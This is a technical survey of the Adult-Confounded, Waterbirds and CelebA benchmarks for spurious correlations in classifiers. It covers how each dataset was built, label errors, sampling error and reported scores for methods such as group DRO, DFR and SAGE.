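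Besides accuracy, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* evaluates *group sufficiency*, a fairness criterion that requires a given score to imply the same probability of the label in every demographic group. This is IRM's invariance condition with demographic groups as the environments. In the training data, EIIL's scores came closer to meeting the criterion across the four subgroups than those of adversarially reweighted learning, although some differences remained. EIIL's predicted probabilities on the test set were also more accurate.

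### Adding milder test sets

A complete reversal is an extreme test. Creager says of a related family of fairness methods that reversing which groups are privileged may be unrealistic. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang and colleagues resampled UCI Adult to make the correlation slightly weaker, with high incomes for 90% of men and 10% of women in the training data. One of their three test sets kept these rates, another had 50% high earners in every subgroup, and the third reversed the training rates.

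They also introduced their own method, EDNIL. Like EIIL, it infers environments, but it uses a network with several output heads, each of which learns a different relation between the features and the label. EDNIL assigns each example to the environment of the head that predicts it best. The network that infers the environments and the one that learns from them are trained alternately, so EDNIL depends less than EIIL on a well-chosen reference model.

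The three scores make it possible to work out how much each model relied on sex. Let a be a model's accuracy on people whose income fits the training pattern (high-earning men and low-earning women), and let c be its accuracy on everyone else. Its accuracy is 0.9a + 0.1c on the first test set and 0.1a + 0.9c on the reversed one. Solving these two equations gives the last two columns of the table:

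| Method | Same rates as training | No correlation | Reversed | Income fits pattern (a) | Income breaks pattern (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| ERM | 92.4% | 66.8% | 40.7% | 99% | 34% |
| EIIL | 76.2% | 73.5% | 70.2% | 77% | 69% |
| EDNIL | 80.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% | 81% | 77% |
| IRM with environments built from sex and race | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.8% | 80% | 79% |

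The test set without a correlation serves as a check, because accuracy on it should be halfway between a and c. For ERM, the midpoint is 66.6% and the reported accuracy is 66.8%.

ERM correctly classified almost everyone who fitted the pattern but only a third of those who did not. IRM was about equally accurate for both groups, but it was given environments that Huang and colleagues had built using everyone's sex, race and income. EDNIL did nearly as well without that information. It was about 12 points less accurate than ERM when the correlation held and about 37 points more accurate when the correlation reversed.

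Huang and colleagues tuned their models on a tenth of the training data rather than on the test sets. EIIL scored 70.2% on the reversed test set, well below its original 78.8%, even though the planted correlation was weaker. The original tuning on test data may explain some of the gap, but the networks also differed.

EDNIL relies on a penalty against environments that simply separate high earners from low earners. Without it, the environments depended only on income, and accuracy on the reversed test set fell to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. A division of the data helps IRM only if the relationship between sex and income differs between environments.

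### Hidden traces of sex

Creager and colleagues do not list their networks' input columns. They assume that the model has no information about which features are sensitive, which suggests that sex and race were among the inputs. The released code is worth checking before comparing scores, because a network given the sex column has a much easier shortcut than one that must infer sex from other information.

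Leaving out the sex column would not remove the shortcut altogether. UCI Adult also has a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a network could still identify the sex of many married people. ERM scored 92.4% in the later experiments, more than the 90% available from sex alone, which suggests that those networks had access to sex or very good proxies for it.

The other features are not entirely stable either. Most high earners in the training set are men, and most in the test set are women. If high-earning women tend to have different occupations from high-earning men, the link between occupation and income also changes between the two sets. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because, for a given label, a digit's shape is unrelated to its colour. Nobody knows Adult-Confounded's equivalent of Colored MNIST's 75% limit, so it is hard to say how far a score of 79%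 could be improved.

### Problems inherited from UCI Adult

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used UCI Adult, and argued that researchers should move on from it. The dataset is old and poorly documented. One of its columns, "fnlwgt", is a weight that the Census Bureau calculated to make its sample representative, not a fact about the person. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still counts Adult as one of three de facto standard datasets in fair classification and uses it alongside a replacement.

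The main criticism concerns the income threshold of 50,000 dollars. The median US income in 1994 was 26,000 dollars, and the threshold was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard logistic regression model is 85% accurate on the whole dataset and 92.7% accurate on women, but predicting a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time.

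To find out how much the threshold mattered, Ding and colleagues traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and reconstructed a slightly larger dataset with exact incomes. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. Making a classifier predict high incomes at the same rate for different groups reduced its accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Conclusions from UCI Adult about how much fairness reduces accuracy therefore depend partly on an arbitrary threshold.

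Adult-Confounded changes the original rates of high income without adding new high-earning women. Only 4% of Black women in the original test set had high incomes. In the new test set the rate is 94% and the subgroup is the same size, so each high-earning Black woman has to appear more than 20 times on average. A model's accuracy on Black women in the new test set therefore depends largely on how it classifies a small number of real people.

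To replace UCI Adult, Ding and colleagues offer five prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey, a much larger census product. The income task has 1,664,500 records for 2018 alone and allows several thresholds. Each task covers the fifty states and Puerto Rico over five years, which makes 255 datasets that differ naturally. When the researchers trained a model in one state and tested it in another, its accuracy and the gap between racial groups changed unpredictably. Over time, accuracy fell slightly while the gap stayed about the same.

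These shifts are more realistic than a planted reversal, but they have no known spurious feature whose strength a researcher can set. Researchers could create one by resampling the new income data as Creager and colleagues resampled the old data, and they would have far more high-earning women to draw from.

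## Waterbirds: bird type against background

Like Adult-Confounded, Waterbirds contains a correlation that researchers set to a known strength. Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to separate waterbirds from landbirds using the bird, which is the intended feature, rather than the background, which is the spurious one.

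### How the images are made

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species name and a mask showing which pixels belong to the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. Sagawa and colleagues combined the two in four steps:

1. They labelled 11 kinds of seabird as waterbirds (gulls, terns, kittiwakes, jaegers, albatrosses, fulmars, puffins, auklets, cormorants, pelicans and frigatebirds), along with six kinds that they class as waterfowl (mallards, gadwalls, mergansers, grebes, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other bird became a landbird.
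2. They kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation.
3. They used the mask to cut each bird out of its photograph.
4. They pasted it onto water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds went onto water and 95% of landbirds onto land. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind went onto each background.

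The resulting groups are very unequal in training:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| **Total** | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Some published test counts are wrong. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) list 2,225 birds in each landbird group, but the figure must be 2,255 for the four groups to add up to 5,794. Creager and colleagues present the validation counts as test counts. Readers can get exact numbers by counting the groups in the metadata released with the images.

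### How tempting the background is

A rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the training images, 18 points more than always answering "landbird" (77%). On the test set, the background rule is right for half the images, and always answering "landbird" is right for 78%. Both rules have 0% accuracy on their worst group.

Waterbirds has no deliberate label noise, so a network that recognised every species could classify every training image correctly, while one that used only the background could not. The background therefore helps only when the network cannot reliably classify the bird itself. In the two-colour version of Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does.

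The background predicts the bird type much more reliably on land than on water. Of the training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds and 56 show waterbirds, so the odds in favour of a landbird are 62 to 1. With a water background, the odds in favour of a waterbird are only about 6 to 1. A network trained on these images therefore needs much stronger evidence from the bird itself to predict "waterbird" on land than to predict "landbird" on water. This is one reason waterbirds on land are usually the group with the lowest accuracy.

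### Two ways to compute the average

The balanced test set makes the small groups easier to measure, but it also changes what an ordinary average means. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images and 11.1% of the test images. The weighted average that Sagawa and colleagues report instead shows how well a model does on data like its training data:

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\;\text{acc}_g$$

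If a network classifies 60% of the waterbirds on land correctly, its errors on that group lower its weighted average by 0.5 points and its plain test average by 4.4 points. In one reported experiment, a network with a weighted average of 93.8% classified only 6.7% of its worst group correctly, so its plain test average cannot have been above 90%.

Both averages are valid, but they measure different things, and "average accuracy" in a paper on Waterbirds can refer to either. Worst-group accuracy avoids this ambiguity because it does not depend on group sizes.

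### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO by training a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in three settings. The first, the standard setting, ran for 300 passes through the data with a weak L2 penalty, which adds λ times the squared size of the parameters to the loss, with λ = 0.0001. The second raised λ to 1.0. The third kept the weak penalty but stopped after one pass.

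| Setting | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Weighted average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | ERM | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

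In the standard setting, both networks fit every training image, so their losses are close to zero and group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. But the *generalisation gap*, the difference between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones, is far larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training image, so it gets some wrong. Under ERM, the errors fall where they raise the average loss least. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would lower training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, and ERM with the strong penalty does get most of its worst group wrong. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, so it cannot accept a high loss on one group to lower the average. The penalty also narrows the generalisation gap, so good training accuracy on a small group is more likely to hold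 on new images.

Both forms of regularisation raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy but lowered ERM's, which fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. After one pass through the training data, the ERM network classified images almost exactly as the background rule would.

The Waterbirds results don't quite fit this explanation. Sagawa and colleagues describe ERM and group DRO as performing similarly in the standard setting. Worst-group accuracy differed by less than a point on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points better. Sampling error in a group of 642 test images is about 2 points, too small to explain the gap. The argument about vanishing losses describes the end of training, and two different networks can both reach zero loss.

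The other odd result is that group DRO with early stopping did better on test images than on training images. This is probably because the training score was computed during the only pass through the data, so it would include the early updates, when the network had learned very little.

Even with the strong penalty, group DRO had a generalisation gap of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term to each group's loss, which makes small groups count as worse than they look in training:

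$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

Here P̂_g is the training data in group g, n_g is the number of images in it, and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. With C = 2, the extra term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the weighted average from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

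Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler method than group DRO. They drew training images from the four groups with equal probability, so each image of a waterbird on land appeared about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. After a wider search over settings, this upweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. On this dataset, most of the improvement comes from upweighting the rare groups, and the worst-case objective adds a few points.

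### Landbirds with the wrong label

Some landbirds are labeled as waterbirds because the labeling script searches for names such as "tern" anywhere in the species name, so it also matches "Western" and "Eastern". *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that the script treats the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) shows the Eastern Towhee with a water label too.

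The released dataset has 2,663 images labelled "waterbird". *Peel, Don't Whack* matches whole words instead and finds 2,483, spread over 43 species. CUB has about 60 images per species, so the difference of 180 fits three mislabelled species better than two. About one in fifteen images labelled "waterbird" is therefore a towhee, a meadowlark or a wood-pewee.

Some landbirds in the dataset are labelled as waterbirds, which limits what a high score can mean. The test set should contain about 90 of these birds, roughly half of them on land, where they make up about 7% of the 642 "waterbirds on land". A classifier that correctly labelled all of them landbirds could score no more than about 93% on that group. A network trained on Waterbirds can score higher by learning the same errors from the training labels. The errors are a greater problem for a vision-language model that has not been trained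 on these labels and only identifies the kind of bird in the image.

LaBonte and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains incorrect labels, but report results on the uncorrected version so they can compare them with earlier results. Most researchers face the same choice. Correcting the labels takes one small change to the script, but it moves 180 images to another class, so the new scores are not strictly comparable with older ones.

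CUB has errors of its own. The makers of NABirds, another bird dataset, found that about 4% of CUB's species labels were wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of classifiers that distinguish very similar categories, used those corrections to create a cleaner version, CUB++, and dropped 119 images whose true species was not in CUB. These errors probably matter less for Waterbirds, because a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull still counts as a waterbird.

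### What 56 images can teach

Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. The script classes 46 species as waterbirds, so that is an average of about 1.2 images per species. If each bird's background was drawn at random, about 13 of those species would have no training image on land. A network that misclassifies a puffin in a forest may therefore have had no such image in its training data.

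Group DRO does not protect against this. Its guarantee covers new mixtures of the groups and assumes that the images in each group represent the group well. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue that this assumption often fails for minority groups. They created new versions of standard benchmarks in which the minority group differs between training and test. They report that existing methods perform very poorly in these tests, even when the same data is simply divided differently into training and test sets.

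Their own method lets each group's data shift as well as the group proportions. Instead of the training images alone, it considers every distribution Q_g within a certain distance of them and trains for the worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\sup_{W_\infty(Q_g,\hat P_g)\le\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

The distance W_∞ limits how far any image may move in the space of features that the network computes just before its final layer. The constant ε sets the overall size of the allowed shifts. Dividing by √n_g makes the allowance for waterbirds on land about eight times that for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues used the same scaling in their adjustment, but only to add a constant to the loss, whereas here it changes the data that the network trains on.

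The choice of birds also affects the test, because each test bird appears on only one background. The waterbirds on land and on water are therefore different birds, and one set may contain more of the difficult photographs. The effect is probably small with 642 images in each group, but researchers can avoid it. The Waterbirds-2S variant in *Peel, Don't Whack* adds a watermark as a second spurious feature and shows each of the 5,794 test birds under every combination of cues, so a difference in accuracy between those groups cannot come from the choice of birds.

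### A validation set with extra minority images

The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. If Sagawa and colleagues had instead set aside a random part of the finished training data, it would have had about 14. One image changes the group's measured accuracy by less than a point when there are 133, but would have changed it by about 7 points with 14, and researchers would have had trouble telling good settings from bad ones.

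Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a balanced validation set is unlike a typical application, and that tuning on a skewed one might be harder and noisier. They chose the balanced set to compare training methods under stable settings. That is a good reason for their own experiments, but later methods have used the validation set for more than tuning.

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) is the best-known example. It trains a network by ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on held-out data in which all groups are equally common. LaBonte and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% with it on Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer cannot create new features, so the ERM network must already have learned to recognise the birds reasonably well, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

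But DFR also learns from minority images that ERM never saw. To test how much the group labels mattered, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on data balanced only by class, and still reached 92.6% without using group labels. The held-out images of both bird types were already split evenly between land and water, so the background didn't help predict the bird type and nobody needed to label it. On CelebA, whose validation set had not been rebalanced, the same method scored 13 points below DFR.

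They also developed a method that retrains the last layer on images where the finished network and an early-stopped version of it disagree. It scored 93.0% with as few as 20 labels from the held-out data, although it used some group labels to choose its settings. Their class-balanced ERM baseline scored 81.9%, far above the original 60.0%, perhaps partly because they also trained it on the held-out half of the validation set, which more than doubled the number of waterbirds on land.

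Some researchers now use a skewed validation set. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use a version of Waterbirds with the usual 56 waterbirds on land in training but only 13 in validation. They chose settings by average accuracy over the two classes, which requires no group labels. Their method, *whitening*, rescales and decorrelates the network's features before fitting a new last layer, so that no direction has an advantage merely because it varies more. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. The gain cannot come from extra minority images, because the validation set had the same bias as the training data. Their training set also has 12 more waterbirds on water and 12 fewer landbirds on land than the usual one, so datasets called Waterbirds may not contain exactly the same images.

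### Pasted birds

Every image in Waterbirds is a composite, so signs of pasting do not reveal the label by themselves, but they do make the images unlike real photographs. A pasted bird keeps the light and focus of its original photograph and casts no shadow or reflection on the new background. If the mask is slightly too wide, the bird also keeps a thin fringe of its old background. For a gull pasted onto a forest, that fringe may be sea, which could help a network classify the bird correctly without relying on the bird itself.

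The scenes are also improbable. Real waterbirds come ashore on beaches, rocks and harbour walls, but the dataset's land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures how well a network ignores an unsuitable background, and is a poorer guide to how it would perform on real photographs of waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds in the test set only because they made the images themselves, and their scripts let others choose different backgrounds or group sizes. Because the birds and backgrounds are separate, researchers can also run more direct tests than worst-group accuracy. *Peel, Don't Whack*, for instance, replaces the bird with one of the other class, leaves the surroundings unchanged, and counts how often the classifier's answer follows the new bird.

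The same separation may favour certain methods. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to tell birds from backgrounds so that it can swap the backgrounds. The detector learns from 287 images on which people marked the bird by hand, not from CUB's own masks. Swapping backgrounds is close to how Waterbirds was made, so success on this dataset is not strong evidence that the approach would work when the spurious feature, such as the gender of a face, cannot be cut out of the image.

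### Recent scores

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) compares methods by the group labels they require. The table shows some of its results, ordered by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | What it does | Group labels used | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | Validation set, for training and tuning | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Minimises the worst group's loss | Training and validation sets | 89.9% | 92.0% |
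| SAGE | Adds generated images of rare kinds | None | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| DISC | Looks for concepts whose link to the label is unstable | None | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Just train twice | Gives more weight to images that a first network got wrong | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| MaskTune | Hides the regions a first network relied on, then trains further | None | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| ERM | Minimises the average loss | None | 73.2% | 90.8% |

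SAGE, Luo and colleagues' method, sorts the training images of each class into clusters of similar images, assuming that images with the same background will often be grouped together. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce images of each cluster, with more for the rare clusters. The classifier trains on the real and generated images together. Finally, SAGE retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated images, much as DFR does with real ones.

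Its worst-group score is within half a point of that of group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image. Methods that don't use group labels can still rely on other outside help. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of other pictures before it was given any of these birds, and DISC uses a collection of human-interpretable concepts. DFR's lead over group DRO is also less surprising because DFR learns from the additional waterbirds on land in the validation set.

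ERM's average accuracy of 90.8% is much lower than the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, even though its worst-group accuracy is higher. The 90.8% is probably a plain average over the balanced test set, so comparing the averages also requires care.

ERM's worst-group accuracy also varied by 4.2 points between runs, and published figures for it range from 60.0% to 81.9%. A method's improvement therefore depends heavily on which baseline it is measured against. The best methods vary much less, and DFR's result changed by only 0.2 points between runs. However, all the runs use the same test images, so this variation doesn't include sampling error, which is about one point for a score near 93% on the 642 waterbirds on land. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the leading methods mean little, especially when scores are this close to the level where the mislabelled birds start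 to matter.

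## CelebA: hair colour against gender

Of the seven datasets, CelebA is the first whose misleading correlation nobody planted or strengthened. Ziwei Liu and colleagues released it in 2015 for research on recognising facial attributes. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each photograph annotated as true or false for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses and pointy noses. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a benchmark by using "Blond_Hair" as the label and "Male" as the spurious attribute. The intended feature is hair colour, and the spurious one is anything else in the picture that indicates the person's gender.

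In the dataset's official split, no celebrity appears in more than one part. LaBonte and colleagues list the resulting groups:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
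| **Total** | 162,770 | 100% | 19,867 | 19,962 |

CelebA's largest group is women who are not blond, and only one of its groups is rare, compared with two in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues call the second class "dark", though it covers everyone without the blond label, including grey-haired and bald people.

### How gender shifts the odds

About 2% of the men in the training set are blond (1,387 of 68,261), compared with 24% of the women (22,880 of 94,509). Because both figures are below half, the most accurate rule based only on gender is to predict "not blond" for everyone. This is right for 85.1% of the training images, but gender adds nothing to that accuracy because the prediction is the same for men and women. The same was true of sex and race in the original UCI Adult data. The Waterbirds background, by contrast, predicts the label well by itself.

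Gender still affects a good classifier's answers, because it changes how much evidence the hair has to supply. Let h be the appearance of the hair and g the person's gender. If blond hair looks the same on men and women, and so does other hair, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid h,g)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid h,g)}=\frac{P(h\mid \text{blond})}{P(h\mid \text{not blond})}\times\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid g)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid g)}$$

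In CelebA, the odds that a person is labelled "blond" are 1 to 3.1 for women and 1 to 48 for men. In an overexposed photograph, the hair might look ten times more typical of blond people than of others. The probability of "blond" is then 76% for a woman and 17% for a man, so the more likely label for the same hair depends on gender. In a clear photograph, where the hair might look 1,000 times more typical of blond people, the more likely label is "blond" for both.

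The odds against a man being blond are 48 to 1, for two reasons. Blond hair is rare in the whole dataset, at 5.7 to 1 against, and being a man multiplies those odds by 8.4. Balancing the two hair colours in training removes the 5.7 to 1 imbalance without using gender labels. LaBonte and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 67.2% that way, well above the usual ERM scores, so part of the failure on blond men comes from the rarity of the blond label.

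### ERM and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network they used for Waterbirds, again in three settings. In the standard setting, training ran for 50 passes through the data with a weak L2 penalty. The second setting used a penalty 1,000 times stronger, and the third stopped training after one pass.

| Setting | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
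|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | ERM | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

Group DRO and ERM tie at 41.1% worst-group accuracy, which fits the argument that group DRO has nothing left to improve once a network fits every training image. The 17-point gap on Waterbirds did not fit that argument. With either form of regularisation, group DRO beats ERM by 49 points or more on the worst group and loses two or three points of average accuracy.

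ERM correctly classifies 41.1% of the 180 blond men in the test set, and its 106 errors on them lower its average accuracy by only half a point. It has learned something about hair, since its average accuracy is higher than the 86.7% it would get by always answering "not blond".

A wider search over settings raised ERM to 47.8% and group DRO to 88.9%. Drawing training images from the four groups with equal probability reached 83.3%. As on Waterbirds, giving the rare group more weight accounts for most of the gain.

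### Lipstick in place of gender

A network's input is the photograph, not the "Male" column, so it could be responding to make-up, beards, long hair or anything else that differs between the men and women pictured. Sagawa and colleagues tested whether group DRO needs groups defined by exactly the right attribute. They repeated the strong-penalty experiment with "Wearing Lipstick" instead of "Male" and added four distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. The five binary attributes and the binary label made 2⁶ = 64 groups, and group DRO minimised the worst group's loss. The researchers then evaluated the network on the original four groups.

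Its worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO with the gender column. Using the imperfect attributes therefore achieved about five-sixths of the improvement over ERM that group DRO achieved with the gender column.

Lipstick works as a substitute because nearly all blond men presumably fall into the "blond, no lipstick" group, which group DRO cannot neglect. But that group also contains women. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10,136 of the images include 5,648 labelled as women and 4,882 labelled as wearing lipstick, so at least about 14% of those women must lack the lipstick label. If the same holds for blond women in the training set, about 3,100 of them lack it, more than twice the number of blond men. A network could do fairly well on "blond, no lipstick" by getting these women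 right, which may be why the score fell short of 86.7%.

The experiment is encouraging for anyone with imperfect annotations, but the researchers chose lipstick knowing that it would be a proxy for gender, so the experiment does not show what happens when nobody suspects the right cue.

Vitry and colleagues searched a network's internal components for the cue, as they had on Colored MNIST, without using any attribute column. The components they flagged seemed to respond to the shape and length of hair and matched the gender column only weakly. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing the same number of random components gave 45.4% on average, but those results varied so much (±17.9 points) that the comparison is weak. They also removed some of the training data to strengthen the correlation, so their network was trained on a modified version of the standard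 dataset.

If hair length is part of the cue, gender may not explain every error on blond men. Short hair covers less of the picture, so some of these men's hair colour may be harder to classify.

### How reliable the annotations are

Liu and colleagues say "a professional labeling company" made the annotations but do not describe how its staff worked. Wu and colleagues checked the annotations in three ways.

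Two people independently annotated 1,000 random CelebA images. They disagreed about blond hair on 101 images, about lipstick on 133 and about gender on only 23. The blond-hair label, which models are supposed to learn, is therefore less clear-cut than the gender label, which records the misleading cue. The 101 disagreements are a large number because few people are blond. If each annotator called about 15% of the images blond, the same share as in CelebA's own labels, they agreed on roughly 100 blond images and disputed another 101. However, they worked from cropped faces and would probably have agreed more often if they had seen all of the hair.

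The second check compared CelebA's labels for 5,068 pairs of images, each pair being the same picture of a face with different editing. The labels conflicted on blond hair in 112 pairs and on gender in 12. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for random labels, blond hair scored 0.083 and gender 0.005. This result is more reassuring about hair colour than the first check, although matching labels can both be wrong.

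Wu and colleagues estimated actual error rates only for the 12 attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. Blond hair was not one of them. For gender, they judged that 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.2% of the "not male" labels were wrong.

Small error rates like these can greatly affect a group as small as the blond men. If 4.2% of the 68,261 training images labelled male really show women, about 2,900 images are mislabelled. If those women are blond as often as the other women, about 690 of them are in the "blond men" group and would make up half of it. This rough estimate is based on 21 errors in a sample of 500, and the true number could be much lower. Hair colour errors could matter just as much, since wrongly labelling 1% of the non-blond men as blond would add about 670 images to the group.

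The two kinds of labelling error change worst-group accuracy in opposite directions. An image of a blond woman labelled as a man is easy for a network that relies on gender, so it raises that network's worst-group accuracy. An image of a brown-haired man labelled as blond lowers the score of a network that classifies his hair colour correctly.

Intermediate shades probably cause much of the trouble with hair colour. *MAAD-Face* (2020) describes a network trained on CelebA's blond-hair labels that then labelled a different collection of faces, leaving out images on which it was unsure. Three people checked 50 of the images it labelled "blond" and 50 it labelled "not blond", and its accuracy was 100% to the nearest percentage point. CelebA's labels were evidently good enough for a network to learn the clear cases, but models tested on the benchmark are also scored on the unclear ones.

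### What 180 photographs can measure

Every CelebA worst-group score that Sagawa and colleagues report corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of 180, so one photograph changes the score by 0.56 points. A score of 41.1% means that 74 photographs of blond men were classified correctly, and 88.9% means 160. The adjustment for group size, which helped a lot on Waterbirds, raised group DRO's score on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%, a gain of two photographs.

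If the 180 photographs are a random sample, the standard error of an accuracy p is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{180}}$$

The standard error is 3.7 points for ERM's 47.8% and 2.3 points for group DRO's 88.9%, which gives group DRO a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 93%. The gap between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of methods that score between 85% and 90% is uncertain.

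Testing two methods on the same photographs helps somewhat, because only the photographs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 16 and neither is really better, that difference still has a standard deviation of √16 = 4 photographs, or 2.2 points.

These calculations treat the photographs as independent, but many show the same person. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) reports 1,000 people in the test set, or about 20 photographs each. The 180 photographs may therefore show far fewer than 180 men, and a network that misjudges one photograph of a man is likely to misjudge others of him. With m photographs per man and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If there were 60 men with three photographs each and ρ were 0.5, the variance would double and group DRO's standard error would rise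 from 2.3 to 3.3 points.

Researchers could move some blond men from the training set to the test set, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

### Recent scores

Luo and colleagues compare their method, SAGE, with earlier ones on CelebA and Waterbirds. Their comparison includes CnC, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for images with the same label.

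| Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| CnC | Validation set, for tuning | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| DFR | Validation set, for training and tuning | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| SAGE | None | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Just train twice | Validation set, for tuning | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| MaskTune | None | 78.0% | 91.3% |
| ERM | None | 44.6% | 95.5% |

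The top score is still the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. Progress since then has mostly been in reducing the need for group labels. SAGE uses none, and its score is lower than group DRO's by about six correctly classified photographs.

Group labels matter a great deal even when a method uses them only for tuning. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure both train without group labels, but when they are also tuned without them, the first drops from 81.1% to 40.6% and the second from 77.2% to 24.4%, both below ERM. The validation set contains only 182 blond men, so these large differences depend on a small number of annotations.

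Holstege and colleagues found that whitening a network's features significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA too, but adding whitening to DFR or two other last-layer methods made no significant difference there.

Scores near 90% may also be close to the limit set by the labels, because two people looking at the same faces agreed about blond hair only 90% of the time. That figure covers all four groups, and agreement on blond men alone may be lower. A network can exceed human agreement by learning how the labelling company tended to label hair, but that would not make it better at identifying hair colour.

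### Whether to use CelebA at all

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* also objects to CelebA on ethical grounds. The "Male" column sorts everyone into two genders on the judgement of outside annotators, and linking that label to hair colour could reinforce views that harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. The researchers write that "CelebA should not be used for benchmarking".

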